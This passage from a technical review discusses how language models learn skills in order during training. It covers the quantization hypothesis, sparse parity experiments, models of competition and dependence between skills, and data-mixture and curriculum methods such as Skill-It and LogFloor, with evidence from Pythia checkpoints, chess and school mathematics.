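A skill reduces the average loss by its frequency times the amount it reduces the loss at each use. The derivation assumes that this amount is the same for every skill, so frequency alone determines the order. When the amounts differ, a model can learn a rarer skill before a more frequent one. Suppose the choice between "which" and "that" comes up at one token in 100, but either word is usually acceptable, so learning the preference reduces the loss by only 0.01 each time. This lowers the average loss by 0.0001. Repeating an unusual surname from earlier in the text might matter at one token in 1,000 and reduce the loss by 3 each time, which lowers the average by 0.003. The surname skill reduces the average loss 30 times as much despite being used a tenth as often, so the hypothesis predicts that the model learns it first.

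Rare skills may also reduce the loss more per use than common ones. Michaud and colleagues consider a model that, without a skill, gives the right token a probability equal to its overall frequency, p. Learning the skill then reduces the loss by −ln p per use, which is 6.9 for a frequency of one in a thousand and 13.8 for one in a million. The rarer skill therefore reduces the average loss 1/500 as much as the common one, rather than 1/1,000 as much. The order of the skills stays the same, and the loss still follows a power law with a small correction.

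The relevant frequency is how often a skill helps predict the next token, not how often its topic appears. A corpus may be full of numbers but contain few places where the next token is the answer to a sum. Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast a capability by estimating how often it would improve prediction in the training corpus. Counting keywords would usually overestimate this.

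### A test on artificial tasks

Michaud and colleagues invented a problem called multitask sparse parity to check whether a network can behave this way. The input is a string of ones and zeros. One part specifies which of 500 tasks to do, and the other contains 100 random bits. Each task depends on its own set of three of the random bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. The network has to learn from examples which of the 161,700 possible sets is the right one. All the tasks are equally hard, but their frequencies follow the power law with a = 0.4, so the most common task makes up about a third of the examples and the rarest comes up about once in a batch of 20,000.

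The researchers trained small networks with a single hidden layer. The loss on each task stayed flat for a while and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, while the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly as a power law. Networks with more training examples or more neurons solved more tasks, roughly in order of frequency. The order was noisier when network size was the limit, and the researchers suspect that in this case the random initial weights influence which tasks a network learns.

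In theory, learning time is proportional to 1/p, but the measured time was closer to 1/p^0.81, so the model learned rare tasks sooner than expected. The loss also fell faster than predicted, with an exponent in training steps of about 0.45 instead of 0.29. The shorter learning times would raise the predicted exponent only to about 0.35. Part of the remaining difference may arise because there were only 500 tasks, while the theory assumes infinitely many.

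The experiment shows that discrete skills with power-law frequencies can produce a smooth loss curve. It doesn't test whether ordinary text has these two properties, because the researchers built both into the data.

### The search for quanta in Pythia

For natural language, Michaud and colleagues recorded the Pythia models' loss on about 10 million individual tokens. Across the six smallest models they examined, the average loss fell with size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083. If the hypothesis is right, the frequency of the kth most common skill should be proportional to k^−1.083, and the 100th skill should take about 12 times as much data to learn as the 10th.

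The same exponent implies an exponent of 0.083/1.083, or about 0.077, for training steps. The exponents measured within single Pythia runs lie between 0.037 and 0.06, so loss fell more slowly during training than the formula implies. In the parity experiment, it fell faster. Small models may run out of capacity before they run out of data, which would flatten their loss curves, but the simple formula evidently doesn't fit both cases.

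They then tried to find the skills by comparing gradients. The gradient for a token lists how much a small change in each weight would alter the loss on that token. If a model uses the same internal mechanism for two predictions, their gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers took 10,000 tokens to which the smallest Pythia model assigned a probability above about 90%, leaving out those it could predict by copying a phrase from earlier in the text. They scaled each gradient to length 1, measured the angle between every pair, and used a standard clustering method to sort the tokens into 400 groups.

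Many, but not all, of the groups made sense. In most of them the model predicted the same token each time, usually for a recognisable reason. One more abstract group contained places where the next number continued a sequence, so the predicted tokens differed but the rule was the same. The team repeated the exercise on a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. One of the resulting groups contained the word "time" after "Once upon a", another contained the comma after phrases such as "A few moments later", and a third contained nouns that the story had already mentioned.

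The sizes of the Pythia groups gave a rough check on the power law. Ranked from largest to smallest, they fell off with a slope of about −1.24, compared with the expected −1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and regard the two as compatible. But when they ran the same method on sparse parity, where the true slope was known to be −1.4, they got about −1.1. Because the method was off by 0.3 there, the Pythia result is only weak evidence for or against the predicted slope.

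The groups also cover only predictions that a very small model already makes with confidence, and the researchers themselves set the number of groups at 400. A skill that matters at one token in a million would almost certainly not appear in the sample of 10,000 tokens.

Liu and colleagues object to the hypothesis on practical grounds, because researchers can look for quanta only after training, and what they find often doesn't match any skill a person could name. This is one reason to start from tasks with known content, as the study of public checkpoints did.

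### Gradual learning curves

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of increasing size. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a token "monogenic" if it depends on one quantum and improves in a single step, and "polygenic" if it depends on many quanta and improves a little with each.

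The problem with this reply is that it can fit almost any curve, because enough small steps add up to a smooth line. Michaud and colleagues concede that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth. They did only one training run per model size, so even the sharp drops could be noise.

A smooth loss curve also doesn't show whether a model is learning discrete quanta. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* uses percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies how connected clusters form, to describe two kinds of dataset. In one, the data fall into separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, much like quanta. In the other, the data form one continuous surface, which a model approximates more and more finely. Loss follows a power law in both cases.

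There is a better reply to the objection about gradual curves, which is that learning in order of frequency doesn't require skills to arrive in an instant. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, replaced the network with equations simple enough to solve by hand. In their model, the strength of each skill is the product of two adjustable numbers. Each number grows in proportion to the other, so progress is slow while both are small and then speeds up. If r is the strength of skill k as a fraction of its final value and r₀ is its strength at the start, then after training time T

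r(T) = 1 / (1 + (1/r₀ − 1) e^(−c p_k T))

where c depends on the learning rate and the size of the target. The curve is S-shaped. For a skill that starts at 1% of full strength, it passes 5% when c p_k T is about 1.7, 50% at 4.6 and 95% at 7.5.

Frequency and time enter the formula only as a product, so a skill that is ten times rarer reaches every point on the curve ten times later and takes ten times as long to rise. If a common skill took 1 billion tokens to go from 5% to 95%, one that is 100 times rarer would take 100 billion. The rarer skill's rise would look gradual across a series of checkpoints, even though the mechanism is the same.

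The equations lead to the same exponents that Michaud and colleagues derived with looser arguments. Nam and colleagues compared the equations' predictions with a real network on sparse parity. They fitted one constant to a network that learned a single task, to account for the time a network needs to discover which bits matter. They then used that constant to predict learning in a network with five tasks. With a = 0.6, the fifth task should take about 13 times as long as the first, and the predicted starting points agreed well with the observed ones over at least ten runs. A transformer trained on five tasks with a = 0.9 followed the same rule, with task k reaching 5% of full strength after a time proportional to k^1.9.

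The equations were less accurate once a skill had begun to appear. The two-layer network took longer than predicted to finish learning each task, because it spreads a task over several neurons that learn at different speeds. The experiment also had only five tasks, and no example involved more than one of them. Nam and colleagues say their model cannot capture complex interactions between skills.

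### How the optimizer changes the timing

The rule that learning time is proportional to 1/p also depends on the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a skill that is ten times rarer causes changes a tenth as large. Adam, an optimizer often used for language models, divides each weight's change by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Once the model has learned the common skills and their gradients have shrunk, the rare skills cause changes of nearly normal size.

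*Physics of Skill Learning* used Adam to train a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, and performance on it began to improve quickly just as the network finished learning the common one, which the paper calls a domino effect. In a simplified model of the same situation, the delay grew in proportion to 1/p under plain gradient descent, never exceeded a factor of two when the optimizer used only the sign of each gradient, and fell in between under Adam. Michaud and colleagues also used Adam, which probably explains why they found 1/p^0.81 rather than 1/p.

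This correction keeps the order by frequency but shrinks the gaps between skills. With the exponent 0.81, the 100th skill in the table would take 16 times as much data as the 10th, instead of 32 times. A skill 100 times rarer than another would arrive about 42 times later, instead of 100 times. A forecast based on uncorrected frequency would therefore tend to place rare skills too late.

Evidence from large language models is mixed. If the exponent for parameters is a, the formula gives a smaller exponent for data, a/(1+a). *Physics of Skill Learning* compares this with Chinchilla, a DeepMind study of how loss depends on model size and data. Chinchilla's exponent for parameters was about 0.34, which implies about 0.25 for data. DeepMind's fit gave 0.28, but a later reanalysis of the same results gave 0.37, which contradicts the formula because it is larger than the parameter exponent.

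### Skills that build on other skills

Both Michaud and colleagues and Liu and colleagues point out that the hypothesis treats skills as independent, so that frequency alone decides the order and learning one skill makes no other skill easier. But frequency can't be the only factor, because Billa's exercises were equally common and learning to multiply two-digit numbers still took about 60 times as many steps as learning to copy digits. That ratio is not far from the hundredfold difference in frequency in the bracket example.

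Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, extend the hypothesis to include difficulty. They give each quantum q two properties. Its demand, p_q, is the share of examples that require it, whether on its own or as part of something larger. Its conditional complexity, κ_q, is how hard it is to learn given what the model already knows. The time to learn it is then

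T_q ∝ κ_q / p_q

and at each point the model next acquires the available quantum for which p_q/κ_q is highest. They illustrate this with a network that has to compute x⁸. Even if every example requires x⁸, learning it directly may be much harder than first learning to square a number and then applying that step three times. Once the network can square, κ for x⁸ falls.

Demand can also explain why components often come before composites. If a model uses a component in several composite skills, every example of those composites adds to the component's demand, so the component's demand is at least as high as that of any skill that uses it. This holds only if the model builds the composites out of the component. If it learns a composite separately, the component doesn't help with examples of that composite, so they don't add to the component's demand.

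The researchers tested the extended theory on variants of sparse parity. In the simplest variant, a network learned 64 unrelated tasks of equal complexity and unequal frequency. It tended to learn frequent tasks first, with a rank correlation between frequency and acquisition time of −0.80 in the main run and between −0.63 and −0.77 in four repeats with different seeds or a different assignment of frequencies. Based on the squares of these correlations, frequency left between 36% and 60% of the variation in the order of acquisition unexplained, even in a setting made to isolate its effect.

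Another variant had parent and child tasks. The child's answer combined the parent's answer with one further parity, so by design the parent was a prerequisite. The team then varied how often the child task appeared in the training data relative to the parent task.

| Child questions for each parent question | Pairs in which the network learned the child first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 of 96 |
| 2 | 7 of 96 |
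| 5 | 73 of 96 |

The functions to be learned were the same in all three rows. When the data had five times as many questions about a child as about its parent, the network usually learned the child first, apparently by a direct route that did not use the parent. Frequency clearly overrode the prerequisite in this case.

In a deeper hierarchy of 60 tasks, learning time was almost exactly proportional to 1/p, and frequency accounted for 91% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. Each further level of depth multiplied the time by only 1.14. Depth probably had such a small effect because the tasks are so similar. Skills in ordinary text differ from one another much more than parity tasks do, as Billa's factor of 60 suggests.

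The theory also predicts that if a task needs two quanta that arrive at different times, its loss will fall in two steps, with a plateau at a calculable height. Minniti and colleagues saw this in a task that combined two parities. The network learned one parity at step 750, and the loss then stayed near the predicted half a bit for more than 10,000 steps, until the network had nearly learned the other. They showed this for only one highlighted task in a single run, but it supports polygenic learning more strongly than a smooth curve could, because the plateau's height could have differed from the prediction.

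### Quanta in a transformer that names numbers

The same paper tries to extract quanta from a transformer trained on a less artificial task, writing numbers in English (346 becomes "three hundred forty six"). The model had three layers and learned from only 300 numbers of up to six digits. The researchers calculated how much the weight changes in each short interval of training helped with each word the model had to produce. They then described the resulting table with a small set of components. Each component has its own curve of progress over time and is either relevant to a given word or not.

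They kept 13 components and used them to build a second model with about 36% as many parameters, which chose the same next word as the original 85% of the time. In a finer breakdown, components that developed later tended to be relevant to fewer words. The theory predicts this pattern, and the method does not force it.

On test data, the all-or-nothing components accounted for 45% to 53% of the variation in each layer. The same number of components accounted for 75% to 79% when they could apply by degrees and be harmful as well as helpful. A good part of what this small model learned therefore doesn't fit neatly into discrete units, even though its task follows a short list of rules.

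The original model made its largest errors on numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002, and the components associated with such numbers were weak. Minniti and colleagues then wrote the naming procedure as a short program, trained a network to follow its steps, and used that network's internal signals as extra training targets for an ordinary transformer. Accuracy on numbers with zeros in the middle rose from 62% to 89%. The transformer could evidently represent the missing skill but had not learned it from the 300 examples alone.

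Minniti and colleagues have not yet applied the method to natural language or to a large language model, and they doubt that complex skills always arrive in one coordinated change. A forecast for a real corpus would need values for both demand and conditional complexity. One can in principle count demand in the text, but not conditional complexity, because it depends on what the model has already learned.

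## Prerequisites between skills and experiments that train them in order

Researchers can measure how far learning one skill depends on another by changing what a model trains on, or in what order, and comparing the results.

### Three senses of "prerequisite"

Skill A is a prerequisite of skill B by design if the people who wrote the task for B made A a component of it. For example, translating a word is a prerequisite by design for translating it and then capitalising it, regardless of how a model arrives at the answer. A is a prerequisite in performance if the model uses A while it solves B. Researchers can test this by disabling the part of the network that carries out A and checking whether B fails too. A is a prerequisite in learning if training on A lets the model learn B from less data.

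These senses can conflict even in column addition. To find the tens digit of 47 + 38, a person adds 7 and 8 and carries the 1, but finding the ones digit doesn't require the tens digit. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, trained a model on three-digit sums, with each question asking for one digit of the answer. When half the questions asked for the tens digit, the model learned the ones digit in 32% fewer steps than when every question asked for the ones digit, so it needed only about a third as many ones-digit questions. Practice on the tens digit helped the model learn the ones digit, even though the task was designed so that the tens digit depends on the ones digit.

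The opposite mismatch also occurs. In parity experiments by Minniti and colleagues, networks usually learned a child task before its parent if the child was common enough in the data.

### The domino model

If skills are independent, a network makes progress on all of them at once, and each takes a time that depends on its own frequency. *Physics of Skill Learning* describes the opposite extreme, in which a network learns one skill at a time and starts the next when the last is complete. If every skill takes time t₀, and the skills are numbered from 0 in order of frequency, the level of skill n at time t is

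s_n(t) = 0 until n t₀, then t/t₀ − n until (n + 1) t₀, then 1

This domino model is a limiting case of a model in which skills compete for the same weight changes. Let u_i be the fraction of skill i that the network has yet to learn, and p_i the skill's frequency. Then

du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (Σ_j p_j u_j + N₀)

where η is a learning speed and N₀ stands for the part of each update lost to noise. Suppose three skills make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the data and nothing is lost. At first, the most common skill receives 90% of the progress. Once the network has learned it, the second skill receives 90% of the progress, because only the 9% and the 1% still compete. The second skill therefore speeds up just as the first is completed.

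The two accounts differ in their predictions about timing. The table uses frequencies proportional to n^−1.5.

| Prediction | Independent skills | Domino model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn the nth skill | proportional to n^1.5 | proportional to n |
| Data for the 100th skill, compared with the 10th | 32 times as much | 10 times as much |
| Effect of making the rarest skill ten times rarer | learned ten times later | no delay |
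| Exponent for the fall in loss with training steps | 0.33 | 0.50 |

In real networks trained on many parity tasks with the best settings of the Adam optimizer, the exponents tended to fall between the two predictions. The domino model also predicts that loss falls with the same exponent for data as for parameters, which fits the reanalysed Chinchilla results better than the formula for independent skills does. Even in simulations, though, skills were learned strictly one after another only among the first few and when frequencies were very unequal. Other skills were learned over overlapping periods and had smoother curves.

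In the domino model, the second skill starts to improve only after the first is complete, even though it doesn't depend on the first. If researchers removed the first skill from the data, the second would start to improve sooner. So when one skill begins to improve exactly when another is complete, the cause may be competition between them, even if it looks like dependence.

One experiment in the same paper separates these causes. A small network was trained on strings of 32 bits to do three tasks. Two were to compute the parity of a different pair of bits, and the third was to compute the parity of all four of those bits. The network began to learn the third task just after it had mastered the first two. Competition could explain this, because parity over four bits gives a weaker training signal at the start. The researchers therefore replaced the third task with parity over four other bits,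 which was equally hard but shared nothing with the pairs. The network learned this version much later, so it must have used what it had learned about the pairs to learn the original. Ranking the tasks by acquisition time would not show this difference, because the four-bit task comes last in both cases.

The competition model can also include dependence between skills, by multiplying a skill's rate of progress by a factor that stays near zero until the skill's prerequisites are learned. In one simulation, the rarest skill was needed for a more common one, which was needed for the most common. The skills appeared in order of dependence, from rarest to most common. Nobody has a reliable way to infer the dependencies from learning curves.

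### Skills that narrow training fails to teach

Examples of a skill alone may not be enough to teach it if the skill has prerequisites. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this with four basic parity tasks, each over its own 4 bits of a 64-bit string, and a composite task over all 16 of those bits. When the training data contained all five tasks in equal parts, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, and those that succeeded typically needed no more than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained only on the composite task learned it within 2 billion examples, even though five times as many of their examples were of that task.

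The size of the search is probably the reason. A string of 64 bits contains about 635,000 sets of 4 bits but about 490 trillion sets of 16. A network that has already found the four small sets only needs to combine their parities. Networks with two hidden layers can do this by computing the basic parities in one layer and combining them in the next. With a single hidden layer, only 19 of 40 networks learned the composite, and they took much longer. They still did better than networks trained on the composite alone, so the basic tasks must also help in some way that does not depend on combining results across layers.

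An experiment can hardly give stronger evidence that a skill is needed. But with no successes in 40 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, and a longer run might have succeeded. The result also depends on how hard the task is to learn directly, since networks could learn the smaller child tasks of Minniti and colleagues that way. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars do not have to learn from a broad corpus of text first.

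### Skill-It: estimating which skills help which

Chen and colleagues looked for prerequisites between skills in language data and built a training method, Skill-It, around them. They draw an arrow from skill A to skill B if training on equal parts of A and B teaches B with no more data in total than training on B alone. This test is demanding because examples of A replace half the examples of B. They call A a prerequisite, but the test only shows that A helps, since the model can also learn B without it.

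The direct way to find prerequisites is to train a model briefly on each skill and on each pair of skills, then compare the losses. For the 23 task categories in one of the researchers' experiments, that would take 276 runs. Training on each skill alone and noting which other losses fall takes only 23 runs, but it is a weaker test, because data for skill A may reduce the loss on skill B while being a poor substitute for data on B. The researchers also estimated prerequisites on a model with 125 million parameters and used them to train one with 1.3 billion.

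Whether the arrows reveal an order depends on how people divide the data. When the researchers divided a set of instructions by type, 97% of the possible arrows were present, so almost every type helped with every other. Among sources of legal text, only 4% were present. Among task categories in the Natural Instructions collection, 43% were present, and a training method can exploit only a graph of this intermediate kind.

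Skill-It then chooses the training mixture in rounds. The share of skill i in the next round is

p_i ∝ exp(η Σ_j A_ij L_j)

where A_ij is the strength of the arrow from skill i to skill j, L_j is the current loss on skill j, and η controls how strongly the mixture responds. The full method adds up the losses over the last few rounds. Suppose grammar helps itself with strength 1 and question writing with strength 0.5, while question writing helps only itself, with strength 1. If η is 1 and both losses are 2, grammar gets 73% of the next round. If the loss on grammar then falls to 0.1 and the loss on question writing to 1.5, grammar's share drops to 34%. The rule therefore favours helpful skills early and moves on as the model learns them.

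The published results let readers separate the benefit of choosing helpful data from the benefit of changing the mixture over time. Both columns compare a method with training on the target skill alone.

| Target skill | Equal, fixed mixture with helpful skills | Skill-It |
|---|---|---|
| Third step in a chain of reasoning | 35.9% fewer steps | 38.1% fewer steps |
| Ones digit of a sum | 32% fewer steps | 59% fewer steps |
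| Writing questions in Spanish | 4.1% lower loss | 5.3% lower loss |
| Detecting a text's stance | 11% lower loss | 13.6% lower loss |

In every case except addition, most of the gain came from adding the right skills in a fixed mixture, with no order. The Spanish case is still striking, because the fixed mixture replaced three quarters of the Spanish question-writing examples with English question writing and with question answering in both languages. The largest experiment did not test the effect of order, because Skill-It calculated the mixture once and kept it fixed. In that experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters scored higher after 1 billion extra tokens of the Skill-It mixture than after 3 billion tokens drawn equally from all sources.

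*Aioli* (2024) later compared Skill-It with equal sampling on six combinations of text sources. Skill-It's perplexity was 0.2 to 0.7 points lower on five of them and 0.6 points higher on the sixth. Unlike equal sampling, Skill-It needed an extra training run for each source to estimate the arrows.

### LogFloor: replaying a small model's sequence

Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, set a different goal. Training continues until the model has reached a target on every skill, so the slowest skill determines the cost. Their method, LogFloor, measures each skill's progress as its initial loss divided by its current loss. A target of 3 means that the loss must fall to a third of its starting value. After each round, the method shifts the mixture towards the skills furthest below their targets:

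w_k ∝ q_k exp(d_k/η)

Here w_k is the share for skill k, q_k is its normal share, and d_k is its remaining shortfall. A smaller η concentrates training more on the weakest skill. Limits and smoothing keep the shares from changing too abruptly.

The researchers recorded the sequence of mixtures this rule produced for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, then used that sequence to train one with 12 billion. They first trained the larger model for three rounds on equal shares of each skill. They then used its scores to find the stage of the small model's training it most resembled, and followed the recorded sequence from that stage without further adjustment. The skills were five kinds of question about short artificial stories from the bAbI collection.

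Over eight runs, the large model reached every target with 39.4% fewer tokens in total than with equal shares, or 37.6% fewer after counting the small model's training. Running LogFloor directly on the large model also saved 39.4%. The average of the percentages saved in each run was 30.9%, with an uncertainty range from 4.6% to 50.9%. All of this training was very brief. The eight runs with equal shares used about 825,000 tokens in total, less than half the number in a single step of Pythia pretraining. The experiment therefore covers the final adjustments to a pretrained model, and the method's gains were weak when the researchers started from the earliest pretraining checkpoints.

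In a second test, on exam questions from five fields, the researchers checked whether the order of the mixtures mattered. They took one small model's sequence, which they had selected before training any large model, and altered it in several ways.

| What the 12-billion-parameter model followed | Training rounds saved | Runs that reached every target |
|---|---|---|
| The full sequence of mixtures | 60.3% | 8 of 8 |
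| The average mixture, kept fixed | 10.3% | 8 of 8 |
| The full sequence, reversed | 6.0% | 8 of 8 |
| The full sequence, shuffled | no total, because two runs failed | 6 of 8 |
| Only the weakest field at each point, in order | 25.0% | 8 of 8 |
| Only the weakest field at each point, reversed | −11.2% | 8 of 8 |

Collapsing or reversing the sequence removed most of the benefit. The order mattered less on the bAbI questions, where training in the correct order saved 35.1% of tokens and training on a fixed average mixture saved 20.1%.

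Skill-It performed badly by this standard. In a separate bAbI test on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it used 7.8% more tokens than equal sampling, while LogFloor used 56.2% fewer. The comparison favours LogFloor because Skill-It's rule is designed to achieve low loss across all skills and does not use the targets.

LogFloor treats each skill separately and does not estimate whether learning one helps with another. Its success shows that a good time to practise each skill can carry over from a small model to a large one, but a skill need not depend on those practised before it. The reversed sequence might fail simply because the model practises some skills too early and partly forgets them before the others reach their targets.

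### Sorting pretraining text by linguistic measures

Curriculum learning usually means presenting easier examples before harder ones. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, tried this with Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, over full training runs of 300 billion tokens. They kept the text the same and sorted passages from low to high by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency, or by verb variety. The frequency ordering therefore began with rare words.

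The orderings changed scores on only a few points of grammar. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points on questions whose object has moved, as in "what Tom bought", and by 4 to 5 points on verbs that express causing something. The gains on moved objects were largest in the three smallest models and absent at 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy by about 14 points on phrases such as "at most two". Sorting by age of acquisition had no consistent effect. The differences reported here are the largest among many grammar tests, so some of their size is probably due to chance.

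When the researchers reversed the order and presented text with varied verbs first, a small model lost much of its accuracy advantage. This doesn't show that simple verbs prepare a model for complex ones, because each ordering also changed when the model read different kinds of text. The frequency ordering, for instance, put much of the computer code early and much of the ordinary web text late. Small models trained in random order also got worse near the end of these long runs, so part of the advantage may come from avoiding that decline rather than from learning grammar sooner.

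Statistics of the weights suggested that the smallest model went through the same sequence of broad phases under every ordering of the text, and that the ordering affected how long it spent in each phase.

### Easy first or hard first in mathematics

*What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a chosen task. The researchers trained three models on the same 20,000 mathematics problems in random order, from easy to hard, and from hard to easy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when they measured difficulty by the number of reasoning steps. The competition problems in MATH are harder than the school problems in GSM8K.

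| Model | Test | Random | Easy first | Hard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | GSM8K | 53.5 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MATH | 21.7 | 25.8 | 19.5 |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 60.4 | 59.8 | 65.6 |
| Mistral 7B | MATH | 18.8 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 62.5 | 60.4 | 70.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 18.6 | 21.9 | 20.3 |

Training on hard problems first gave the best results on the easier test for all three models, but the best order on MATH differed between models. Sorting problems by other measures of difficulty gave different patterns. When problems were sorted by how predictable the model's own solutions were to it, Llama scored 65.4% on GSM8K with easy problems first and 60.2% with hard problems first. The paper's general rules also conflict. Its introduction says that harder tasks often favour hard-first training, but its discussion of problem difficulty says that easy-first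 training works better on harder tests. Jia and colleagues conclude that no order is best in all cases.

Each test had 512 problems, which alone gives every score a standard error of about two percentage points. Differences between training runs add more noise. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, measured that noise with 761 fine-tuning runs of 12 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. The largest effect of training one skill before another was 6.2 percentage points. Two repeats of that comparison gave effects of 1.0 point in the same direction and 1.5 points in the opposite direction. The effect also changed direction between runs for two of the six pairs of skills they repeated. Many of the differences Jia and colleagues report are smaller than 6 points, so they may not replicate.

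Training on two skills mixed together worked reliably better than training on them in separate blocks, by 4.8 points. About three quarters of that gap arose because models trained in blocks forgot part of the skill they had practised first. An experiment that tests only the skill trained last would miss this forgetting. Order can therefore affect final scores even if neither skill helps the model learn the other.

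### Ordering data by the parts of a mechanism

A more promising approach is to base the order on what researchers know about a mechanism inside the network. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Should Data Teach?* for the copying mechanism of induction heads, which they divide into three operations: linking neighbouring tokens, matching repeated ones and copying what followed. They selected natural text that exercised these operations and trained a 160-million-parameter model on it in different orders. Training first on text that exercised the whole mechanism and then on text that exercised mainly matching worked better than the reverse order or a mixture of the two. Prediction improved overall and on mathematics and code, but not on web text.

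They also trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with 1.2 billion tokens of selected text placed at the start. After 82 billion tokens, this model predicted held-out text better than an ordinarily trained model did at the end of its run, and it kept its lead. Both runs used the same set of text. Ordinary training also formed the mechanism, so the early text helped but wasn't necessary.

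In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a model trained on formal logic before language finished with an average of 87% on 17 language tasks, compared with 77% for a model without the logic phase. The researchers discarded everything tied to the logic vocabulary before language training began, so the benefit must come from the rest of the network. Training first on sorting and other set procedures gave no improvement (77%), and training first on nested brackets gave a small one (80%). The choice of tasks somewhat favours the extra phase, because the researchers kept only tasks on which at least one model with some kind of training before language reached 80%.

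### Needed, helpful or only earlier

Suppose models nearly always learn skill A before skill B. To find out why, researchers can replace the training data for A with neutral text, so that B remains equally common, and see whether models learn B differently.

| Result for B without A | What it suggests about A | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not learned within a generous budget | needed in practice | parity of 16 bits without the four smaller parities |
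| Learned, but with more data | helpful | third step of a reasoning chain without the earlier steps |
| Learned with the same data or less | only usually earlier | second skill in the domino model |

A component skill may appear before its composite because the composite needs it, because the component is more common, or because the component's test is easier to pass. The order that Liu and colleagues found in public checkpoints, including its inversions, cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

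Removing a skill from natural data is much harder than removing it from parity tasks, because other examples can teach much of that skill. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games in which neither side ever gave check. At the first check of a new game, the models' top-ranked legal reply matched the move played in 65 to 68% of games, compared with 68 to 71% for models trained on all games. Games without checks had taught them most of what they needed to choose between legal replies, but they were much worse at recognising which moves were legal.

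In a related experiment, the models read replies to check but received no training signal from them. When the researchers restored that signal, the models learned to answer check with less than 1% of the data an untrained model needs, or up to 7.5% counting the steps needed to restart the optimizer. Learning a made-up rule of equal difficulty, which permuted the correct moves, took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as learning the real one. So general chess training had prepared the models for this skill in particular, not just made them faster learners.

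The same study found that learning one way to get out of check did not help a small model with another, although a chess teacher might treat both as one skill. The researchers took a model that had never seen a check and trained it on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which no piece can block. The probability it gave to legal moves in new positions of that kind rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, that probability fell from 39% to 35%.

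## Whether the order matches human ideas of difficulty

Teachers start with the skills they consider easier, teaching addition before algebra and the parts of a procedure before the whole. If the same skills are hard for models, models should learn in an order similar to a school syllabus, and anyone who knows a subject well could predict that order. The competing prediction is that a model learns whatever most improves its next-token predictions at that point, regardless of what people find easy. The two orders could differ because of power-law frequencies, or because a question can contain strong hints about one part of its answer and none about another, even if both parts are equally common.

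The two predictions often agree, but they differ for the digits of a sum such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. Children learn to start with the ones column and finish with the thousands, because each later column needs the carry from the one before. A model that learns from hints should learn the thousands digit first, because numbers with large first digits tend to have large totals.

### School mathematics

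Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) describes how Stanford researchers Shubhra Mishra, Gabriel Poesia and Noah D. Goodman tested whether language models learn math skills in the order schools teach them. They built MathCAMPS, a set of several thousand questions based on 44 kindergarten to grade 8 skills from the Common Core, the mathematics curriculum of most US states. Software generates each problem in symbols, along with its answer, and a language model turns the symbols into a short story. The language model then translates the story back into symbols, and the software discards the problem if the answer has changed.

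When the team tested Olmo checkpoints on these questions, skills tended to appear in an order that correlates with the curriculum, with simple arithmetic before algebra, even though the training data were jumbled. Ai2 gives no figure for the correlation.

The team's results for Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model mostly follow the order of school grades, with an exception. A fifth of the way through training, the model did best on a kindergarten skill, adding and subtracting within 5. Two-fifths of the way through, it still answered only 37% of those questions correctly, and by then it did equally well on two first-grade skills involving word problems with numbers up to 20. Around the midpoint, however, it began to do well on a sixth-grade skill, evaluating expressions with exponents. The final checkpoint reached 30% accuracy on only seven of the 44 skills, so this run provides little evidence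 about the order of the rest. Early checkpoints also often repeated the question instead of answering it, which would hide any arithmetic they could do.

Fully trained models generally score lower on math from higher school grades, but with exceptions. Across more than 20 models from 2024 or earlier, the average score was 91% on first-grade questions, 59% on fifth-grade ones, 78% on sixth-grade ones and 38% on eighth-grade ones. Over all nine grades, the rank correlation between the order of these averages and the school order is about 0.88. Individual models fit the school order less well. Gemma 7B and phi-2 had almost the same overall score but differed widely on two skills taught in fourth grade. Gemma solved 94% of the problems in multiplying long numbers and phi-2 solved 22%, while on comparing fractions Gemma scored 19% and phi-2 90%.

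It is hard to tell whether the models follow the school order because later skills are harder, because they are rarer, or because they depend on earlier ones, since all three would put arithmetic before algebra. Small sums appear in recipes, prices, sports reports and children's stories, while simultaneous equations appear mostly in teaching material. Schools probably teach small sums first partly because people use them so often. Solving equations also involves arithmetic, so worked equations give a model practice in both.

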